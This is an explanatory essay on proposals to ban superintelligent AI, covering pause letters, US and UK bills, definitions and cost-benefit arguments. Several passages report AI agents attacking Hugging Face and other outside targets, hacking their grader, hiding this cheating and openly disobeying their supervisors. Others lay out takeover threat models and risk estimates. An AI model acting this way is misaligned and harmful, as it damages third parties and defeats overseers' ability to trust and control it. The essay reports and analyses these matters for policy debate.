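# Whether dangerous AI development can be banned, and the case for influencing the leading developers instead

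## What is a ban on dangerous AI, and what is the alternative?

A ban on dangerous AI is a legal prohibition on building a defined class of AI, either with no end date or until stated conditions are met. Most current proposals target superintelligence, which is AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Supporters want governments to forbid it before any company builds it, because they doubt that anyone could control it afterwards. Opponents argue that a ban could not bind everyone able to build such a system, or that it would be a mistake even if it could. Many of them would rather try to change how a few leading companies behave.

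### Frontier models and who makes them

The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Each is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training program tunes on enormous quantities of text, code and images until the network performs well. Engineers choose the data, the size of the network and what the training rewards, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and they often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Training also takes a lot of computing power, or compute, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the two best-known appeals in this debate, wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of compute in a training run is "a good proxy for how powerful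 it is".

A frontier developer is one of the few companies that train such models. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three of them: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies also train large models. The Chinese companies' best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) are some months behind the leaders. Both camps rely on there being so few frontier developers. The institute stressed in 2023 that its proposed pause would affect "a very small pool of actors", and people who prefer persuading developers to imposing a ban have the same few companies in mind.

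People want to stop these companies partly because they worry about misuse. The institute pointed to 2022 research showing that a model for designing medicines could instead generate novel biochemical weapons. A general-purpose model with that kind of skill could help many more people do harm, including people with little training.

The other part is loss of control. Training rewards behaviour that developers can measure, and a model may learn to pursue something other than what they intended, which researchers call misalignment. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but it matters more in an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, running code and using other computers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes a recent case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the AI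 platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could, by his own estimate, take over the internet within six to twelve months using a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

Those who worry find the timetable hard to dismiss because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work. Amodei writes that this has begun across the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate past anyone's ability to understand or control them. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype, and people who sell AI do have a motive to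 exaggerate its power. But they would also bear much of the cost of slowing down, so the motive alone doesn't show that their warnings are exaggerated.

### What each remedy would forbid

A ban on superintelligence prevents a company from training a model much larger than its last one if the result would fall in the forbidden class, and this holds until the ban is lifted. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all frontier training, so the company can train the model once a set date passes or a regulator finishes its work.

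Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. In Amodei's account, a company keeps training but takes enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that it has done so. Ordinary regulation need not limit speed. A company may train any model at any time, provided that it runs the required tests, reports incidents or admits auditors, and these duties last as long as the law is in force.

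Any of the four can apply to one country, a group of countries or everyone. A ban or pause that binds some capable developers or states and leaves others free is a partial ban, and much of the opposition to bans is to partial ones. An international ban would also need verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement.

### Proposals since 2000

The idea of banning dangerous AI predates the technology. In an essay in Wired (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy called for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Later proposals were more specific and focused on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty produced by the Machine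 Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. By September 2026, bills in the United States and Britain sought a ban, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The American bill, which Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, combines a ban with a pause. Also in September 2026, a group of heads of state jointly called for control of frontier models. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed their call as a first step on behalf of the Future of Life Institute.

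| Date | Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | Bill Joy's essay in Wired | Give up research into the most dangerous technologies |
| March 2023 | Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | Stop training above the level of GPT-4 for at least six months |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold |
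| November 2025 | Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | Restrict large training runs and dangerous research, under US and Chinese leadership |
| July 2026 | Employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* | Develop the tools to slow automated AI research |
| By September 2026 | US and British bills | Ban superintelligence; the US bill would also pause advanced AI until a regulator is running |
| September 2026 | Heads of state's joint call | Manage AI risk internationally |
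| September and November 2026 | Essays by Amodei | Slow the growth of capabilities, at first by voluntary steps and then by law |

### The 2023 pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include every key actor. If the companies could not arrange that quickly, the letter called for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditing, that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. The letter also called for measures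 that would outlast the pause, such as new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, and legal liability for harm.

The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting the eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names in the first days, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few of the early names were fake. By 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures. Its list of prominent signatories included three research scientists at DeepMind, but none of the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

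Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and others thought the letter distracted from harms AI was already causing. Amodei argued in 2026 that nobody could have used the time well, because the models of 2023 were too weak to show the failures that matter. Studying them, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now.

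The length of the pause was also a problem. The institute said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but it conceded that the coordination the pause was meant to allow would "undoubtedly take longer". It hoped that a common stop would relieve the competitive pressure on companies that privately wanted one, and that political will would follow.

The companies did not stop. A year later, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the letter had more than 30,000 signatures and that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He could point to some action by governments: a US executive order directing developers to share safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at the first global AI safety summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter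 caused, and the AI Act had been in preparation since 2021. The episode is decent evidence that an appeal to competing companies will not make them stop, but it is poor evidence about a legal ban, because no government tried the moratorium that the signatories had asked for as a fallback.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched its second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It sets no six-month period and names no particular model, so it has not become dated as the earlier appeal did.

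The Statement doesn't specify who judges when scientists agree or how much public support is enough, and depending on the answers the prohibition could last three years or forever. Its preamble describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, sets a lower bar of "most" cognitive tasks. Russell, who signed, told the press that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A prohibition with conditions for lifting it is still a ban as most people use the word, but Russell has a point about the burden of proof, since developers could build the AI once they had shown it was safe.

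More than 800 people had signed at the launch, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The unusual mix of signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of modern AI, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and Prince Harry also signed. The count later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

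The institute released a US poll with the Statement. It found that 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the last figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, since the other 95% must include people who want something milder or have no view. The 64% figure is the one relevant to a ban, but it comes from a campaigning organisation, and it measures agreement with the idea without mentioning any drawbacks.

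The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the Statement didn't explain how a moratorium would work, and that working out the details would be very hard. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the Statement by arguing that a public consensus motivates people to work out the details, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. Events since then partly support Alexander's view. The draft treaty appeared a month later and the bills within a year, though no country has yet enacted a ban.

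### Three meanings of "not possible"

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These are different objections, and "infeasible" can mean two things, so someone who says a ban is impossible may be making any of three claims.

The ban might be wrong even if everyone obeyed it, if Amodei is right that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Many signatories of the 2025 Statement answer that narrower tools could supply the benefits without superintelligence. Amodei's remaining reason, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, looks like a moral objection but has force only if the ban would fail to bind those states.

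Even if a ban is right, it might be unenforceable because violators could hide. Joy thought that verification would be "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", and that it gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work. Nuclear inspectors could measure radioactivity, but software can be copied freely, and a company training a forbidden model may look much like one training a legal model.

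The last claim is that governments would never agree, however good the inspectors were. Joy recalled the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the United Nations never adopted. The blog Astral Codex Ten conceded that a deal with China is "not technically prevented by the laws of physics" but said it "sounds really hard". Scher and colleagues, who want such a deal, accept that the political will does not yet exist. That is a much weaker claim than saying governments would never agree, and political will can change, since there were no bills to ban superintelligence as recently as 2023.

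Evidence for one of these claims often has no bearing on the others. A poll can show that voters want a ban, but not that inspectors could find a hidden data centre. The second and third claims are linked, though, because states that distrust each other are more likely to sign an agreement if they can check compliance. Scher and colleagues therefore put verification at the centre of their draft.

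### The rival proposal

The alternative is to influence the few leading developers, so that the companies most likely to build dangerous AI build it more carefully and the rest of the industry follows. Amodei's version is a race to the top, in which a safety-minded leading company publishes its methods and wins staff and customers because of them, which leads its rivals to copy it. Employees, campaigners and governments can also press companies to act, for instance to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access like an employee's.

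## Can a law define the AI it forbids?

A developer needs to know before starting a training run whether the run is legal. A law that forbids dangerous AI makes this hard, because a model's abilities may become apparent only in testing, or later, when a customer connects it to new tools. Suppose a law bans models that can help someone design a biological weapon. A company that trains a larger general-purpose model may find in testing that its model has this ability. By then the dangerous model exists and the company has broken the law. The company could have been sure of complying only by not training the model at all.

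Lawmakers can give companies earlier warning by regulating something they choose at the start, such as how many chips they use. But the number of chips is only a rough measure of danger, so such a law will stop some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones. Most disagreement about definitions is about how much of this error to accept in exchange for a limit that companies can identify in advance.

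### Outcome, capability, activity and input

A law that defines the forbidden AI by outcome bans what people fear, in this case superintelligence. The 2025 Statement took this approach. A company can't get around such a definition by inventing a new training method, and voters can understand it without a technical education. But there is no agreed test for superintelligence, so engineers can't say how close their next model will come to it.

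Lawmakers can instead list dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. Evaluators already test for many of these. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Test results give a court evidence to examine, but they arrive after at least some of the training, and testers can fail to draw out a skill that the model has. Many of these skills are also useful, since a model that finds security flaws for an attacker can find them equally well for the people who have to fix them.

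A third possibility is to forbid an activity, most obviously automated AI research, because it leads to recursive self-improvement. Managers know what work they have assigned, so they can comply before any dangerous model exists. But AI already writes much of the code at AI companies, and lawmakers would have difficulty separating that from research AI runs by itself. Companies could also rename the work. The blogger tsvibt (2024) foresaw this problem with a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person, in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* A company might claim that it was only building a scientific tool that could think well but not act well.

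Inputs are the easiest thing to measure in advance. Sanders had already tried to regulate them with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced that March to stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes safety legislation. The draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) defines a data centre by its buildings, equipment and server racks, which an inspector can check. However, the moratorium would block new data centres for medical AI as well as those for frontier developers, and it would leave existing ones running. Better methods can also get more out of the same hardware. OpenAI announced its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, in September 2024. About four months later, university researchers added similar abilities to an existing model for less than $5,000.

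### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, combines all of these approaches except perhaps the ban on an activity. It is meant to stop companies "from building machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced the full text on 23 September.

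The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. A system can qualify in either of two ways, one of which compares it with humans. In the one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released, a system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. The text introduced later is narrower and requires a system to outperform humans in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

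An AI also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" in this. Evaluators can test for parts of this ability, such as hacking or deception, but they can't safely test the whole, so a court would have to rely on experts' judgement.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define by an amount of training compute. The pause would start immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. From then on, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. Requiring plans in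 advance partly solves the problem of notice, because officials could refuse a project before training, but they would have to predict its results with much the same information as the company.

The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence. It would supervise the removal of abilities such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence and use tools such as export controls to keep others abroad from building it.

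### Are today's models already superintelligent?

Whether the ban would cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini depends on which humans Congress wants them compared with. Under the summary of 3 September, an AI qualified if it matched people across a broad range of tasks. The leading models write software, translate between dozens of languages, solve advanced mathematics problems and answer questions about law and medicine. Few adults can do all of that, so if the comparison is with an ordinary adult, the ban would already cover these models and the department would have to supervise their destruction. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, the ban probably wouldn't cover them yet.

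The later text sets a higher threshold but still does not specify which domains count. To show that a model beats humans in "most" domains, a prosecutor would also need a list of them, and could choose programming and examinations. The company's lawyers would add running a business or comforting a frightened patient.

The rest of the bill suggests that the sponsors mean something well beyond today's models. If the leading models were already permanently banned, the bill's pause and charter system for advanced AI would have little to apply to, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. American judges also tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. So the human-performance test probably doesn't cover today's models, but a company might not learn that a new model is banned until after training it.

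Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which is harder on existing AI. Roll Call lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Today's models can deceive. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A strict ban on deceptive systems would cover models companies have already built. The bill may not go that far, since Stan describes self-modification as only a warning sign for officials to watch for. The difference matters because a ban on these characteristics would apply years earlier than a ban on superintelligence.

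### The British bill

British campaigners defined the AI they want to ban by its threat to national security, without comparing it to humans. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, wrote a bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 with an almost identical definition, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

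Under this wording, a model could outperform every chemist and lawyer in the country and remain legal if it could not defeat the state. This is closer to what people fear than a count of domains, but it is no easier to test in advance. "Circumvent" could also include much weaker systems, since criminals circumvent the police every day. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* uses different wording. It describes systems that "can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", so a system would have to be able to do all three.

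The draft bill mainly regulates precursors to superintelligence. Ministers would have to monitor compute, with designated suppliers recording who uses it and for what. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI's skills in four areas: cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. They might have to filter training data, for instance, or make sure that training did not reward those skills. Intentionally pursuing automated AI research would be a crime even if no superintelligence resulted. The maximum penalty would be the same as for building a superintelligence, which is life imprisonment for a person and, for a company, the greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover.

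ControlAI's draft also covers developers who don't know what a model will do, by making it a crime to recklessly risk a dangerous result. A court would presume a substantial risk if the company's work had materially improved one of the four skills. The prosecutor would then have to show that the company disregarded that risk when a reasonable developer would not have. A self-reporting scheme would protect companies that took the required measures but accidentally produced a dangerous result.

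This draft is more careful than the American definition, but it would restrict much more than superintelligence. Better general-purpose models tend to be better at hacking and persuasion too, so a company could hardly train a stronger one in Britain without risking prosecution. The research offence, by contrast, leaves a gap. It applies when AI shapes the aims or methods of research that no person has specified or approved before each important stage. The draft's test for the four skills disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but the research offence has no such wording, so a company might argue that its work was legal because a manager had approved every stage, even without reading anything.

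Like its American counterpart, the bill includes international measures. It would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban and to convene an international meeting on the subject every six months.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said the American bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again. Support is uncertain even among people who share the sponsors' fears. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

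Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which rarely passes without government support, and the government has refused to support it. More than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In October they were still struggling to agree on how far rules should go (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

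### Should the law name precursors instead?

Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban as whatever could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a lawyer objects that a rule defined only by that outcome can't take effect until humanity is extinct, when it can no longer be enforced. Courts can tolerate vague definitions of ordinary crimes because a mistake does not end civilisation. The lawyer expects AI companies to satisfy the letter of a vague law while defeating its purpose, and to treat any fines as a cost of business. The paper therefore recommends precise thresholds and strict liability, under which a company is liable for crossing a threshold whatever it intended. The model is nuclear treaties, which restricted concrete precursors of a bomb.

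The objection does not hold against every definition that mentions catastrophe. Both bills forbid systems that *could* do terrible things, and a court can rule on what a system could do before the system does it. Criminal law also deals with facts that nobody can observe directly. Murder, tsvibt's example, depends on what the killer intended and believed. The lawyer is right, though, that a description of catastrophe gives little guidance to a company planning a training run.

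Defenders of the broad slogan reply that campaigners can leave the details to whoever drafts the law. Supporters of the 1994 US assault weapons ban campaigned against "assault weapons", and the law itself listed specific models, features, and magazines holding more than ten rounds. The lawyer accepts that a slogan can be looser than a statute, but wants campaigners to have thresholds ready when a legislator asks for them.

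The same law also shows how a list can fail. Some of the features it listed had more to do with a gun's military appearance than with its power, and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. Nuclear controls have worked better because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, which is hard to obtain unnoticed. If superintelligence requires enormous training runs, compute could play a similar role. But if a new algorithm is enough, any list of precursors will be out of date when it matters, and lawmakers will need a broad definition as well to cover what they failed to foresee. The British draft has both a list and a broad definition, which seems the better design.

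### What a law deters even when people can evade it

Even a badly drafted ban might slow the work. tsvibt argues that researchers want to publish their ideas and to feel that society regards their work as good, or at least harmless. A law against AGI research would deprive them of both, and knowing that the police had a mandate to investigate would deter others. A clearly worded law would add to the effect by giving researchers who feel trapped in a race a shared reason to leave it. Some may welcome that, since current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, have endorsed the American bill.

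Investors have even more reason to be careful. Frontier developers need billions of dollars and sell their products openly. Few funds would put that much into a company that a court might dissolve.

American export controls on encryption are a reason to doubt that the threat of prosecution would stop dangerous AI development. For a time they made it illegal to send software with strong encryption abroad, but the software got out anyway. The threat should work better against AI developers as long as training a frontier model takes a large staff and many chips, since one person can copy a program. It will also frighten some people whose work is legal, particularly if the definition is vague, because cautious companies will avoid anything the law might cover while bolder ones test its limits. It would have little effect on a secret state laboratory, whose researchers don't expect to publish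 and whose government funds the work.

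## Would a ban be morally justified?

The main moral argument for a ban is that AI companies are exposing everyone to a risk of death without asking them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares them to a taxi driver who asks a passenger whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse. When Sam Altman decides whether OpenAI should release a new model, he consults almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. A good model is worth far more than five minutes, but far more lives are also at stake. Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint when he left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

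In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto. Häggström accepts that this can't apply to a technology that affects everyone, since a single refusal would stop it, and hardly any large engineering project could go ahead under such a rule. He asks instead for democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue. Polls are a poor substitute for such a vote. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, for instance, covered one country and did not follow a campaign in which voters could hear both sides.

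Someone dying of cancer could make a similar complaint about a ban, having never agreed to wait for a cure. Supporters can answer that a developer creates a new danger, whereas a ban leaves people with illnesses they already have. That answer is incomplete, because a government enforcing a ban forcibly stops others from helping those people. But governments already do this when they keep untested drugs from dying patients, who would risk only their own lives. A developer of superintelligence would risk everyone else's, so the case for stopping it is stronger.

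The harm would also be irreversible, because nobody would be left to learn from human extinction the way doctors learn from a failed drug trial. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely but called for further work, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 used similar language about whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Both projects went ahead, and both groups turned out to be right. But experts sometimes miscalculate. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

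Nobody can demand zero risk, so supporters of a ban have to say how much risk is too much. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not.

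### How high is the risk?

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). His estimate covers the next ten years, and he considers current risks low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

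Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, is worried about a much shorter period. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and thought it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current course. Over three years, he put the chance of a takeover near 50% if the companies took no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

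An AI takeover could happen without human extinction. In a lecture that *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die", which is a weaker claim than Hubinger's. Earlier estimates, most of which Scher and colleagues collected for their draft treaty, differ in similar ways.

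| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |
| Amodei | By 2025 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10–25% |
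| Bengio | 2023 | AI turns out to be catastrophic | 20% |
| Researchers at leading AI conferences | 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at all tasks | 38% of them said at least 10% |
| Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares | 2025 | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Almost certain |

These estimates are personal judgements, since there are no past superintelligences to check them against. People who think the danger is negligible seldom become safety researchers, so the table probably overrepresents people who are worried. The conference survey reached a broader group, and 62% of its respondents put the chance below 10%. But it was done before AI agents could do much, and some of the evidence since then, such as the attack on Hugging Face, gives more reason for concern.

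Even the lower estimates would be alarming in any other industry. A 1% chance of killing everyone means an average of 82 million deaths. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear regulators require strict safety measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

### What would a delay cost?

Unlike nuclear power, however, superintelligence might cure ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues that building it is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a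 life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

Those figures count against a permanent ban, but they are little help in judging a temporary one. A government deciding whether to delay superintelligence by a year needs to know how much safer the delay would make it.

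About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every death if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay would then result in 60 million deaths, but each percentage point it took off the chance of universal death would save 82 million lives on average. Among people now alive, the delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.73 points. The exact threshold is a little lower, 0.66 points at a risk of around 10%, because some of those who die while waiting would have died in an AI catastrophe anyway.

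Anyone who thinks the risk is 10% should therefore support a year's delay if the year's work would remove a fifteenth of that risk. If the risk is 1%, the work would have to remove nearly three-quarters of it. Ordinary causes would kill a tenth of the people now alive in about 14 years, so a longer ban would lose more of their lives than it saved, even if it reduced a 10% risk to zero. Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last decades, and to justify that for people now alive, they need a much higher estimate of the risk or a lower estimate of the benefits.

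A lower estimate of the benefits is reasonable. A ban on superintelligence would leave narrower medical AI legal, so the only additional deaths would be those that superintelligence alone could prevent. If those are half of all deaths, the break-even point halves, and a ban that eliminated a 10% risk could last about 27 years. Counting deaths also treats an 80-year-old's death as equal to a child's. That makes sense if AI would give both centuries more life, but not if it would give the 80-year-old only a few extra years.

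Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence allows for gradual progress in safety, and the best wait under it is usually no more than a few years. His formula amounts to launching once the risk of catastrophe falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the wait is about eight months.

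But this result depends on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year because that rate, held constant, gives people an average of 40 years to live. Only about 0.75% of people die each year, since most deaths come late in life and much of the world's population is young. With the actual rate, the same formula gives a wait of about eleven years, or slightly less after allowing for ageing. Bostrom's simplification matters little over several decades, but it makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be.

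### Do future generations count?

All of these calculations leave out people who don't exist yet. Bostrom (2003) counted them in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, and came close to the opposite conclusion. He estimated that humanity forgoes at least ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the nearby galaxies. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction or a similar disaster by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

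The conclusion is similar even if the future population is much smaller. Häggström cites an estimate, also by Bostrom, that the Earth alone could be home to 10¹⁶ future people. If they count as much as people now alive, a year's delay is justified when it lowers the risk by about six parts in a billion.

This still assumes that humanity would be safe while it waited. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also end the human future, and superintelligence might prevent both. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent can easily be rational for humanity. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year and that superintelligence would remove them. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points,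 even for someone who cares greatly about future generations.

| Who counts, and what superintelligence would prevent | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| People now alive; every death | 0.73 points |
| People now alive; half of deaths | 0.37 points |
| People now alive; a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
| People now alive and 10¹⁶ future people; every death | 0.0000006 points |
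| The same people; every death and a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.1 points |

If we count only people now alive, whether a ban is justified depends mainly on how many deaths only superintelligence could prevent. If future people count equally, those deaths hardly affect the total, and the answer depends on whether a delay lowers humanity's total risk of extinction. If a badly designed ban would slightly raise that risk, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers, concern for future generations becomes a powerful argument against it. That concern also rules out a permanent ban if superintelligence is essential to a great future, because Bostrom defines an existential disaster to include anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential.

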